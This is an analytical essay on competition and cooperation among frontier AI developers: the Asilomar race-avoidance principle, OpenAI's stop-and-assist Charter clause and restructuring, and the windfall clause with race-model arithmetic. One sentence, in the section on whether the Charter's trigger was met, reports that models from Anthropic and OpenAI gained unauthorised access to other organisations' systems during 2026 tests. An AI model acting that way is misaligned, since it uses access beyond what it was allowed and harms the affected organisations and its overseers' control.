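More than 1,500 people had signed by the end of January, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, 2017), and the total later reached 5,720. The signatories included Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and Musk, a co-chair of OpenAI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), which also reports that research leaders at Google Brain, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI endorsed the principles. California's legislature endorsed them in August 2018.

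### What the race-avoidance principle asks for

The fifth principle in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), "Race Avoidance", reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards."

The fifth principle is easy to confuse with the eighteenth, "AI Arms Race", which is about armed forces and reads: "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." Toby Walsh, an AI professor who signed the principles, told the Future of Life Institute that he worried about militaries fielding "stupid AI" that could not tell combatants from civilians. A company could follow the eighteenth principle and still rush to release a chatbot. Hibbard complained that this principle did nothing about economic and political AI races. He did not mention the fifth, which does apply to commercial developers but wouldn't have met his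 objection, because it allows them to race as long as they don't cut corners on safety standards.

It is unclear what would count as breaking the principle. A developer that tests every model thoroughly but refuses to discuss safety with anyone has cut no corners, but it has not cooperated. Two developers that talk every month and agree to shorten their tests because they take too long have cooperated. Whether they have also cut corners depends on how much testing they ought to do, and the principle refers to "safety standards" without naming any. Developers had no agreed standards for advanced AI in 2017.

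The principle also names no body to settle such a dispute, and no event, such as a dangerous test result or a rival's upcoming release, that would require a developer to act. By contrast, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were discussing a self-regulatory body in September 2026 that would be modeled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

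The principle is too vague to show whether Hassabis or Musk kept his word. A developer that shortened its tests to beat a rival and rejected every offer to work on safety together would plainly violate it, but most real conduct is less clear-cut.

### Could companies avoid a race?

In August 2017 the institute published researchers' reactions to the fifth principle. *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) also quoted Musk, who had signed the principle months earlier and had recently said that companies "kind of have to race" because a competitor that raced would crush one that did not. Someone in a prisoner's dilemma could consistently hold both positions.

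Susan Craw, an AI professor, supported the principle but thought teams racing for a product would find it hard to cooperate. She also saw little way to police it beyond relying on people to accept it. The philosopher Susan Schneider expected trouble from countries and corporations with a stake in secrecy.

Two of the others focused more on why anyone would cut corners. Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist, called it an act of selfishness because, in his view, the only reason to race at the expense of safety is a belief that you will get a disproportionate share of the benefits. But people can also race because they fear a rival's victory, as Musk feared DeepMind's. Someone with that fear can cut corners for what he sees as the public good, and an appeal to conscience might even make him race harder.

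John Havens of the engineering association IEEE argued that companies that cut corners on safety also innovate less, because working through safety standards leads to better products and more trust. If that were always true, companies would face no dilemma and would hardly need a principle against cutting corners. It is probably true of faults that customers notice quickly, but much less likely to be true of a rare catastrophe, where most of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product.

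The philosopher Patrick Lin gave the best defence of an unenforced norm. He regarded race avoidance as part of research culture, and said that to get people to cooperate, "you've got to develop the culture first". This could work in an assurance game, where a laboratory will take care if it has some reason to expect the others to do the same, even without the threat of a fine. A public statement signed by Hassabis and Musk gives it a small reason to expect that. A norm also gives employees something to cite when they think their own company is rushing.

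The Partnership's record modestly supports this argument, since companies voluntarily adopted some of its guidance. But following advice on hiring data workers is a much smaller sacrifice for a developer than delaying a release. The argument also fails if the game is really a prisoner's dilemma, or if laboratories keep their conduct secret, as Schneider feared, because then nobody can tell whether the others are following the norm.

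Lin thought the AI community lacked cohesion because its researchers came from so many fields. Safety research was an exception in 2017. Amodei had co-written both papers, spoken at Asilomar and joined the Partnership's board, and he knew his counterparts at DeepMind well enough to publish with them. Such ties are hard to extend to strangers, and Conn noted that the Partnership's members were mainly Western while companies in China and elsewhere were trying to catch up. Craw had expressed the same reservation about the whole principle, saying it would "really depend on who's in this space with you."

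## 2018–2026: OpenAI's promise to stop competing and assist a safer project

In April 2018, fifteen months after the Asilomar conference, OpenAI first published its Charter, a short statement of principles. It includes a promise that applies to a named company and sets a trigger for action, neither of which the Asilomar principle did. The programmer Simon Willison found that the Charter's text had not changed since at least March 2019. He traced its wording because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft also depended on the meaning of AGI.

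In the Charter, OpenAI worried that the final stage of AGI development could become a race that left too little time for safety. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. OpenAI would settle the details in "case-by-case agreements", and it gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of a condition that might trigger the promise.

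On paper, OpenAI offered to give up more than any other kind of cooperation would require. This made more sense for OpenAI than for an ordinary company, because OpenAI also wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build safe and beneficial AGI. A company that means this would lose nothing it cares about if a careful rival built AGI first.

### What the words leave open

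OpenAI did not say which values a "value-aligned" project must share. Presumably it meant its own, which in the Charter include benefiting everyone and not unduly concentrating power. But its founders worried about DeepMind more than any other rival, and only seven months before the Charter, Sutskever and Brockman had written that they feared Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship. If DeepMind had come close to AGI in 2019, OpenAI could have said that DeepMind was not value-aligned and refused to help, and it would have been hard to accuse OpenAI of breaking its promise.

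"Safety-conscious" describes an attitude that nearly every frontier developer claims to have. A checkable version of the promise would require the rival to have passed certain tests, or to have published its safety rules and followed them for a year.

The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work," but it is unclear whether "work" includes physical work such as plumbing and nursing. If it does, AGI needs capable robots and could arrive years later than if only office work counts.

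The words "before we do" are ambiguous when two companies are about equally close to AGI. Suppose a rival is twelve months from AGI and OpenAI is fourteen. The rival will probably finish first, so OpenAI should stop competing. But OpenAI could reply that both companies are close, and that the rival did not get close first.

The two-year trigger has a similar problem. If "success" means building AGI first, three equally matched companies would each have at most a one-in-three chance, so none would reach the threshold even if one of them was certain to build AGI within two years. The clause would then have no effect in a tight race, the situation that accounts for much of the danger in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. If "success" means building AGI at all, all three companies could pass the threshold in the same month, and the clause has no rule for which of them should give way. OpenAI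 offered the two-year figure only as something a typical trigger "might be".

It is also unclear what OpenAI would do to keep the promise. Assisting could mean lending a few safety researchers or handing over its computing power and its best model. In 2018, when OpenAI had no mass-market product, "stop competing" mostly meant giving up a line of research. Today it could mean withdrawing ChatGPT or only ceasing to train larger models. The rival would also have to agree to the terms, and might not want OpenAI's help.

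The Charter doesn't say who makes these judgments, so they fall to OpenAI, which has the most to lose from an honest answer. OpenAI also committed in the Charter to being "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because it thought safety advocacy alone would not be enough, and a company working hard to stay in front will rarely conclude that someone else is clearly ahead.

### How a promise to yield could slow a race

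Suppose that a follower is some way behind a leader. If the follower keeps racing, it has a 30 percent chance of winning, and the hurry on both sides creates a 20 percent risk of a disastrous accident. If it stops and assists, the leader wins and the risk falls to 5 percent. The follower values its own safe success at 1, the leader's safe success at some fraction v, and a disaster at 0. (In the terms of the 2013 race model, v is 1 minus enmity.)

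Assisting is then worth 0.95v to the follower, and racing is worth 0.8(0.3 + 0.7v), or 0.24 + 0.56v. Assisting is better when 0.39v is more than 0.24, or when v is above about 0.62.

People who don't care which company wins should always want the follower to assist, since that raises the chance of a safe outcome from 80 to 95 percent. A follower with a v of 0.8 would also prefer to assist, but one with a v of 0.5 would rather race, because racing is worth 0.52 to it and assisting 0.475. In that case, a promise made years earlier could help by holding the company to a choice it no longer wants to make.

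But OpenAI promised to assist only a value-aligned project, whose success it ought to value highly. If v reflects only OpenAI's view of the rival's intentions, the promise mostly covers cases in which OpenAI would be willing to help anyway, which Downs and colleagues would call shallow cooperation. Financial interests lower v and make the cooperation deeper, because investors and employees with shares in the follower are much better off if their own company wins, however admirable the leader is.

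The example also depends on the leader using the extra time to be careful. If the follower expects its help to cut the risk only to 10 percent, it needs a v above 0.71 to prefer assisting, and at 15 percent it needs a v above 0.83. If it thinks the leader would run the same 20 percent risk with or without a competitor, assisting is never better, even if it values the leader's success almost as much as its own. So the follower has to trust the leader both to use AGI well and to slow down once the follower stops competing. It has to judge this before it stops, when it can see little of what happens inside the leader's company.

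Other competitors weaken the case in the same way. If OpenAI stopped competing today, the leader would still have several rivals in the United States and China, and might hurry almost as much as before. The clause makes most sense in a race between two companies, which is roughly how OpenAI's founders saw their contest with Google.

A leader that believed the promise might take more care in the last months before AGI, since it would no longer fear that OpenAI would overtake it. But the promise could also give companies another reason to rush until they are close to AGI, if the first to get there would gain its rival's staff and computers.

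### The approach between OpenAI's board and Anthropic

OpenAI came closest to joining forces with a rival in November 2023, for reasons that had little to do with any forecast of AGI. Its board fired Altman as chief executive on Friday 17 November and had discussed a merger with Anthropic by the end of that weekend.

Sutskever was on the board and had wanted Altman gone. He testified about the discussions in October 2025 for Musk's lawsuit. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he recalls a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He didn't know whether Anthropic had approached Helen Toner, another board member, or the reverse. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call with the board, and Anthropic's side said it was excited about the idea but also described practical difficulties. Sutskever was "very unhappy about it." He remembered the other directors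 as much more supportive, Toner most of all. The talks lasted "extremely briefly" and ended because of obstacles Anthropic had raised, though he could not name them.

Toner's account at the 2026 trial was more reserved. She testified that making Dario Amodei chief executive was "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options," according to AIChief's *OpenAI Board Eyed Anthropic Merger During "The Blip"*. According to Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos*, she said that OpenAI's whole executive team was then threatening to resign, and that Mira Murati, whom the board had expected to steady the company, had become unwilling to serve as interim chief. Sutskever repeated his version in court on 11 May, and Toner disputed his recollection on X the same day, according to The New Guard's *Closing Arguments*.

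The two accounts are compatible on most points. A director can favor an option more than the other directors do and still regard it as one bad choice among several. The accounts do not establish who made the first approach or how seriously Anthropic took it. The deposition is the better evidence because the other three pages are brief summaries, but it records one man's memory, almost two years later, of a chaotic weekend.

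Calling this a use of the stop-and-assist clause would be a stretch. In his account of the talks, Sutskever did not mention the Charter or suggest that Anthropic was about to build AGI. The directors needed someone to run the company. Still, a merger under Anthropic's leadership would have looked much like the assistance OpenAI had promised in 2018, and a majority of the board was apparently willing to discuss it.

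The same weekend, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever remembered Toner answering that it would be consistent. Given the Charter's wording, she had a point, since the mission is a good outcome for humanity and OpenAI could in principle serve it by ceasing to exist. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with her, but that in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no. Altman was back within a week. The episode also showed a practical limit on the promise to stop competing. A board that ordered OpenAI to do so would need its executives and researchers to stay and help the rival, and in 2023 the executives were ready to leave over Altman's removal, a much smaller change.

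### What the attorneys general kept

Until 2025 the Charter had some legal weight. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* describes how the operating agreement of OpenAI's for-profit company put its duty to the mission and the Charter's principles above any obligation to make a profit. Directors who wanted to invoke the stop-and-assist clause could have cited that provision if investors complained.

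In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn the for-profit company into a public benefit corporation, whose directors balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The plan did not mention the Charter. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object, because both supervise charities and OpenAI's parent was a nonprofit. Delaware's attorney general legally represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity" (Delaware News, 2025). In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI cited the Charter for its definition of AGI, which was on the same web page as the promise to stop competing. OpenAI also wrote that it had changed its structure over the years to pursue its mission "in the face of intense competition from for-profit companies" (OpenAI, 2025).

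The two offices let the restructuring go ahead in October 2025 in return for 20 concessions. One, in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), is that the new public benefit corporation (PBC) "will publish" the OpenAI Charter, which "describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission." A lawyer in the Delaware office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got", according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the restructuring. Page Hedley, who signed the statement, worked at OpenAI when it wrote the Charter. The coalition concluded that OpenAI had recommitted itself to the clause, but added that the clause would be legally binding only if it were in the corporation's certificate of incorporation, which it is not.

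The memorandum gives the Charter less protection than it gives the mission. The corporation needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission or its governance guidelines, and the nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of mission. Neither requirement mentions the Charter. The memorandum also cites the Charter by web address without reproducing its text, so OpenAI might argue that it may edit the page as long as it publishes the current version. California could reply that it agreed to the Charter as it stood in October 2025, and a San Francisco court would settle the dispute.

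The clause may get more support from another part of the memorandum, which says that when the corporation's directors deal with safety and security issues, they may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests. The directors could therefore cite investors' losses as a reason not to yield to a safer rival only if yielding counts as business strategy rather than a safety issue. OpenAI has not said publicly how it interprets "safety and security", as Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model, which covers part of "stop competing", but the memorandum gives it no explicit power to make the corporation help anyone else. A merger like the one the board discussed in 2023 would probably need the nonprofit's approval and advance notice to California.

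Much therefore depends on the nonprofit's directors. By late 2026 there were 11, nine of whom also sat on the corporation's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review by campaigners. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026. Christiano's background suits the clause, because he worked with DeepMind's researchers on safety while at OpenAI, but he has only one of the 11 votes.

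The restructuring also removed the cap on shareholders' returns. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) had described that cap and the clause as two ways in which OpenAI's structure aligned its incentives with a good outcome. Without the cap, investors lose more if OpenAI stops competing. Keeping the promise would therefore require a larger sacrifice from the company than in 2018, while the promise's legal basis is weaker.

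### Had the trigger already been met?

In March 2026, critics argued that the condition in the Charter had been met and that OpenAI was therefore obliged to stop competing. Their argument depends on four premises, some stronger than others.

One premise is that AGI was more likely than not within two years. OpenAI was in a poor position to dismiss this. Not For Private Gain reported that Altman later said he expected the company to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026, although such a system may not meet the Charter's definition, which sets a high bar.

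The argument also depends on a rival being ahead of OpenAI. If Altman's forecast is right and OpenAI is about to build AGI itself, nobody else is about to build it "before we do". Developers keep stronger models in-house for months, so critics could not prove that a rival was ahead by pointing to public models that did better than OpenAI's on some tests. The leading companies were so close that an outsider could not establish who was nearest to AGI, and the companies probably could not either.

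The rival must also be value-aligned and safety-conscious. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, since its founders left OpenAI over safety and OpenAI's board had considered putting them in charge. The evidence has become more mixed since March. Not For Private Gain noted that in 2026 Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, though it judged OpenAI's incident more serious. Reasonable people could still disagree about whether Anthropic, or any frontier developer, qualifies.

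The weakest premise in the argument that OpenAI broke its promise is that a better-than-even chance of success within two years obliges it to act. OpenAI wrote only that this "might be" a typical trigger, and left the actual conditions to agreements it has never announced. Someone who accepts the rest of the argument therefore still could not prove a breach.

The clause is too vague to judge whether OpenAI has kept it. The critics had a stronger case about its spirit. OpenAI has had since 2018 to decide how it would recognise a safer project in the lead. It could have published a procedure, or asked an outside panel to decide, without conceding that anyone was ahead. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI in November 2025 to disclose how it would put the clause into practice, and was still asking in September 2026.

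### The principles of April 2026

On 26 April 2026, OpenAI published a new statement of principles under five headings: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The stop-and-assist clause is not under any of them. Euronews (2026) compared the new text with the Charter and said OpenAI would no longer step aside.

That claim went further than the evidence. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, did not announce that the Charter had lapsed, and Not For Private Gain found the Charter still on OpenAI's website in September, with the stop-and-assist clause intact. OpenAI thus has two sets of principles. It told California that it would use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission, but in its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) said that the five principles from April guided its work.

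The closest thing to the old promise is a sentence under "resilience", in which Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work." This is broader than the Charter in one respect, because the other efforts need not be ahead of OpenAI or share its values. It could describe a pause that all the leading companies take together. But it is a forecast that does not specify a trigger, commit OpenAI to stopping, or suggest that OpenAI would let a rival finish first.

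OpenAI's reasoning has also changed. In 2018 it saw a race as the danger, and its remedy was for one competitor to drop out and help another. In April 2026 Altman strongly preferred a future in which people hold power in a decentralised way to one in which "a small handful of companies" controls superintelligence. On his blog that month, he compared AGI to a "ring of power" and wrote that the answer was "for no one to have the ring", as Euronews reported. On that view, helping the leader is close to the worst thing OpenAI could do. In the worked example, v would be low even for a rival that never caused an accident. By 30 November, Altman and Brockman were writing in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that commercial competition "helps prevent a concentration of power", although they also called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes.

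This is a respectable view, close to the one Musk gave in public when OpenAI began. It is also a reason to withdraw the clause, which OpenAI has not done. Altman promised in the April principles to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he did not mention the largest commitment missing from the new text. Not For Private Gain says OpenAI has given little public indication of how it now regards the clause, and asked the company to confirm in its first annual report to the public whether it is still committed to it.

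## 2019–2021: Plans to make cooperation pay, and the windfall clause

OpenAI promised in its Charter to give up a race it wanted to win, and asked for nothing in return. Between 2019 and 2021, several researchers, including some at OpenAI, looked for ways to make cooperation in a company's own interest.

### Why the market may not reward safety

In 2019, Askell and colleagues asked why drug companies, which like AI developers profit from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most likely reason was that regulation, lawsuits and lost customers already make it expensive to sell an unsafe drug. They judged these pressures to be weaker for AI.

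Buyers can't easily tell how safe a complex AI model is, and its developer may not know either. Waiting to see which systems fail is a poor plan if a failure could be catastrophic. Some of the harm also falls on people who didn't buy the product, as when a car with faulty brakes hits a pedestrian. And no court can make a company pay more than it owns, so shareholders lose no more from a disaster that causes a hundred times that much damage than from one that just bankrupts the company.

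The argument assumes that being first brings an advantage. Askell and colleagues admit that latecomers often do better, because they can copy the leader's research and learn more about the market before entering it. They say their paper analyzes the more pessimistic cases.

### Five factors that favour cooperation

Askell and colleagues list five factors that make a company more likely to cooperate. Each corresponds to one term in the company's decision, so the assurance game from the first section can show how they work. In that game, developer A does better by taking care if the probability p that developer B takes care is above one third. The examples and changed payoffs in the table are invented.

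| Factor | Example | What changes for A | A takes care if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | B lets A's staff watch its safety tests | A's estimate of p rises | 33% |
| Shared upside | Hospitals buy more AI once every developer has a good safety record | Both careful: 5 becomes 6 | 25% |
| Low exposure | A has long contracts and keeps some customers if B rushes ahead | Only A careful: 0 becomes 0.5 | 20% |
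| Low advantage | B would stop sharing safety findings if it caught A cutting corners | Only A cuts corners: 3 becomes 2 | 25% |
| Shared downside | An accident in a reckless race would lead governments to ban both companies' models | Both cut corners: 1 becomes 0.5 | 20% |

Real events rarely change only one of these numbers. When two developers are almost level, for instance, each gains more by cutting corners and has more reason to suspect that the other will. Trust can also reinforce itself, since a company that sees a rival trusting it has more reason to trust that rival, and distrust spreads in the same way.

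The paper's four strategies follow from these factors. Developers and researchers should correct false beliefs, such as the belief that companies' interests conflict more than they do. Companies should work together on shared problems, including safety research. They should also open more of their work to outsiders, who can reward restraint only if they can see it. Governments, customers and the companies themselves should reward high standards, for example by giving careful developers early access to the newest computing hardware.

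Other industries offer some evidence on whether companies can do this by themselves. American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect plants and share good practice, and it earned a better reputation than Responsible Care, a similar programme in the chemical industry. Askell and colleagues suggest that this may be because the nuclear institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose real penalties. If they are right, an AI industry body with no regulator behind it would probably resemble the chemical programme more.

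In a footnote, they mention one more way to change the payoffs, which is for companies to agree in advance to share the winnings.

### What the windfall clause requires

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested such an agreement in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A company would promise to give humanity any profits above a very high threshold, such as a trillion dollars a year. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) turned the idea into a proposed contract in *The Windfall Clause*, and O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) described it at greater length in a report of the same name.

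They define a windfall relative to the size of the world economy, because a trillion dollars may be an ordinary profit in a much richer world. Their indicative threshold is an annual profit, before tax, of at least 1 percent of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Payments work like income tax brackets, with each rate applying only to the profit inside its bracket:

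| Profit as a share of world output | Share of that slice the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a company makes a profit of $2 trillion in a world economy of $120 trillion, roughly today's size. It owes nothing on the first $120 billion. It owes 1 percent, or $10.8 billion, on the next $1,080 billion, and 20 percent, or $160 billion, on the remaining $800 billion. In total, the company gives away $170.8 billion, about 8.5 percent of its profit, and keeps more than $1.8 trillion before tax.

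O'Keefe and colleagues included the 1 percent bracket mainly to get companies used to paying while the sums were small. A company that had made these payments would also find it hard to tell a court later that it had never meant to be bound.

In 2018, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to owe anything under the clause. Apple, the most profitable technology company, earned about 0.06 percent of world output. AI companies have since reached the lowest threshold. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, earned about $132 billion in 2025 even after tax, so it would owe at least $120 million, a small sum for a company its size. Its profit was little more than a tenth of the $1.2 trillion at which substantial payments begin. OpenAI, which still loses money, would owe nothing.

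### Why a company might sign, and why early

The clause would be a contract between the company and a "distributor", such as a trust, which would receive the money and spend it for the public good. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American courts would enforce it, because they tend to uphold promises to charities.

Shareholders might object that directors have no right to give away so much. But according to the report, courts judge a decision by what the directors could expect when they made it. In 2005, for example, Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg stock options that later brought him more than $5.3 billion. That would have been absurd pay from a company then worth about $100 million, but nobody knew at the time what the options would be worth.

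A promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars can be cheap when a company makes it. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company in 2019 with a 1 percent chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards. Discounting future payments by 10 percent a year, they put the cost of the promise at about $649 million in 2019. By comparison, Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away $447 million that year.

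In return, the company would get goodwill from customers, an advantage in hiring researchers who care about ethics, and perhaps some protection from governments that might otherwise seize or heavily tax its profits. These benefits would start the day it signed.

The low price depends on the windfall being unlikely and far away. If the same company thought it had a 10 percent chance of a windfall starting in ten years, the same method would put the cost at about $170 billion, some 260 times as much. O'Keefe and colleagues anticipated this, writing that "the clock is ticking". A leading developer that believes its own AGI forecasts could no longer treat the clause as a low-cost gesture.

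### Would it slow a race?

O'Keefe and colleagues give four public reasons for the clause: to help people who lose their jobs, spread wealth, smooth the transition to advanced AI, and strengthen the norm of developing it for the common good. They do not list slowing a race, but *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* argues for the clause on that ground by adding it to the 2013 race model of Armstrong and colleagues.

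In that model, teams cut safety because they mind losing. If the winner must give part of the prize to causes that the losers also care about, losing hurts less. The effect depends on the share of the prize that the winner gives away, t, and on how the companies feel about the causes, w. If w is 0, they value the donation as highly as a victory of their own, and if w is 1, they consider it no better than a disaster. The clause multiplies the enmity between the companies by

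(1 − t) / (1 − tw).

In the earlier case, two companies with enmity 1 and µ = 1 know nothing about either side's capability, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. If both promise half the prize to causes for which w is 0.2, enmity falls to 0.56, each company takes 90 percent of the possible precautions, and the risk falls to 10 percent. Each company's expected payoff also rises from 0.25 to 0.585, because the prize is much more likely to survive and each company values the donated half whoever wins.

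The brackets O'Keefe and colleagues propose are much too low for this. The company with a $2 trillion profit would give away only 8.5 percent of it, which in the same example would cut the risk from 50 percent to 46 percent. Even a company that earned a tenth of the world's output would give away only about 18 percent, and the risk would still be 41 percent. A clause strong enough to slow a race would have to take a far larger share of profits, and companies would be less willing to sign it.

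In the model, though, companies often should make the pledge. With two companies, enmity 0.5 and µ = 2, both gain by pledging the entire prize as long as w is no more than about 0.4. The more dangerous the race, the less the companies need to like the causes they would fund, because they have more to gain from avoiding disaster. This result depends on the companies seeing the danger. A company that considers a catastrophe very unlikely would expect to donate a lot for little benefit.

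Larks (2023), in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, disputes a different assumption, that the losers will like where the money goes. Without a clause, a founder who owns a tenth of an AI company gets a tenth of the profits. If a clause takes half the profits and management chooses the causes, the founder still has 5 percent to spend on anything and a large say over another 50 percent. For someone with strong political views, that could be a bigger prize than the original tenth, and a rival with opposite views would have more reason to race. The rival may also own shares in the winner through ordinary investments, and the clause would shrink the dividends.

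This objection is serious, and the model supports it. If the winner values its chosen causes as highly as its own profits, and its rivals mind those causes as much as they mind the winner's profits, the clause does not reduce enmity at all. One reader replied that the distribution plans O'Keefe and colleagues sketched would put the money in a trust outside the developer's control. Larks answered that no company had set up such a trust, as far as he knew, and that managers would probably have great influence over its design. He proposed that all the companies name the same beneficiaries in advance, for example by promising everyone an equal cash payment.

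### Competitors, loopholes and timing

Investors might prefer a company that has not signed the clause, since it can offer them all of a windfall. The clause would then handicap the more public-spirited developers. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that this is a real danger. They tentatively suggest that the company owe the distributor shares instead of cash, so that it can still sell new investors shares with a stronger claim on the profits.

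This seems unlikely to work for long. If new shares are exempt from the clause, a start-up can sign while its founders own everything and then sell exempt shares in every funding round, until the clause covers only a small fraction of the company. If new shares are not exempt, investors have the same reason as before to invest elsewhere. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the clause may not be worth pursuing if it can't avoid creating perverse incentives.

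*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* proposes a better solution, a clause that takes effect only when every competitor has signed, so no company can lose by signing first. But a single refusal blocks the whole scheme, and with developers in several countries, at least one refusal is likely.

A company that had signed could also try to hide its windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues have good replies to the obvious tricks. The contract can count the profits of all subsidiaries together, so moving money between them achieves nothing. The company can't lawfully pay everything out as dividends first, because it must account for its debts before paying shareholders. It also wouldn't gain by selling its AI to a company that had not signed, because the sale price would count as profit.

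Jan Leike, who had worked on the 2017 paper about learning from human preferences, was more worried about ways to evade the clause that nobody had thought of yet. In a 2020 critique, which a colleague later posted as *jan leike on the windfall clause*, he imagines a company with annual profits of $11 trillion. He writes that it would be rational for that company to spend up to $10 trillion in one year on escaping the clause, while the people who drafted it might have had $10 million. He could find no court case in which one side had clearly outspent the other by much more than a thousand to one, let alone a million to one.

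His figures assume the clause takes nearly everything. Under the proposed brackets, the company would owe about $2 trillion and the ratio would be 200,000 to one, which hardly weakens his point. A reader objected that legal spending has diminishing returns. That is true in a functioning court, but O'Keefe and colleagues themselves fear that a company this powerful could bribe or threaten judges. One of their suggestions is to give the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in litigation. *England & Wales & Windfalls* raises a more ordinary problem, the lack of remedies in those countries if a developer simply breaches the clause.

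Another doubt is that a payment that may fall due in thirty years, or never, seems unlikely to affect what a company does this year. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause with a fund that would own shares in AI companies and pay dividends to the public from the start. They agree that companies would get used to such a fund sooner, and might resist it less as their profits grew. But fewer companies would agree to the fund, because it would cost them money immediately. They therefore defend the clause as easier to sign, which is a weaker claim than that it would change companies' behaviour now.

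In the race model, the date of the payment matters less, because a company restrains itself if it believes the winner will pay. Companies may even be more willing to sign late, once they know each other's strength and can see how dangerous the race has become. The exception is a leader so far ahead that it can already take full precautions. It would give up part of its prize without becoming any safer, so the company most likely to earn a windfall may have the least reason to sign.

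### Who signed

*Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause* (AABoyles, 2020), posted on the forecasting site Metaculus in May 2020, asked whether this would happen by 2025. The question resolved "No" in February 2025, when the 121 forecasters put the chance at 1 percent. There is no public sign that any frontier developer has signed a windfall clause since.

The nearest thing to the windfall clause in practice was OpenAI's profit cap. When OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019, it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they had put in, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Because the nonprofit would receive everything above the cap, the cap was much stricter than the clause's brackets for a very large windfall, but it applied only to OpenAI.

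OpenAI dropped the cap in its 2025 restructuring, before it had any profits to distribute, so this promise counts as withdrawn. In a letter to employees that May, Altman wrote that a cap had made sense when it looked as if one AGI effort might dominate, but not in a world with many great AGI companies. By that account, OpenAI gave up its main means of sharing a windfall because it had competitors, although in the race model sharing is most useful when developers compete.

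In place of the cap, OpenAI's nonprofit received about 26 percent of the shares, and the right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. That right is a small windfall clause with a definite trigger. The public may well get more than it would have under the cap if OpenAI is only moderately successful. But if OpenAI becomes as rich as its founders once imagined, private shareholders will keep most of the money that the cap would have sent to the nonprofit.

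Founders have promised more than their companies have. In 2024, Altman signed the Giving Pledge, a nonbinding promise by billionaires to give away more than half their wealth. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80 percent of their wealth. Each founder chooses the causes, so Larks's objection applies fully to these pledges. A founder still has to win the fortune before giving it away, and the pledge gives a defeated rival no say in where it goes.

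Companies' broader proposals for sharing AI wealth mostly rely on governments. In March 2021 Altman suggested that the United States tax large companies at 2.5 percent of their market value each year, payable in shares, and divide the proceeds among all adult citizens. Such a tax would cover companies that refuse to sign a windfall clause, at least within one country. O'Keefe and colleagues had favoured a voluntary contract partly because they thought it was more politically feasible than a tax with global benefits. So far neither has been adopted.

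## By the end of 2021: who forecast cooperation and who forecast a race

The windfall clause was a plan to change how rival companies would behave. Forecasts of how they would behave without intervention are harder to find. Between 2014 and 2021, many authors explained how a race might start, but few said how likely they thought one was.

### Warnings and forecasts

Demis Hassabis gave a typical warning in January 2017, the month of the Asilomar conference, when he said he wanted to avoid a "harmful race to the finish" in which developers cut corners on safety. The political scientist Allan Dafoe quotes him in *Governing the AI Revolution*, a set of conference slides. Hassabis was expressing a fear, and he didn't say what he expected DeepMind's rivals to do. He predicted only that coordination would be a big issue globally and hard for national governments, which would turn out true in almost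 any future.

Dafoe also listed as a common misunderstanding the belief that anyone who draws attention to a technological risk must think it probable. People may study a risk simply because they think attention could reduce it.

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom warned of a race among AI developers. *Superintelligence 28* (2015), notes and comments from an online reading group, summarises his case for collaborating early, while nobody knows who would benefit most. He proposed that developers start by endorsing the principle that superintelligence should be only for the benefit of all humanity.

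One member of the group defended focusing on bad cases, arguing that effort does the most good where developers have incentives to behave badly. Authors who follow that advice will write about races even if they think most companies will behave well, so the number of warnings from these years is weak evidence of what those authors expected.

Another member had no doubt that everyone would support Bostrom's principle beforehand, but forecast that whoever gained an advantage would be unlikely to share it, least of all with competitors.

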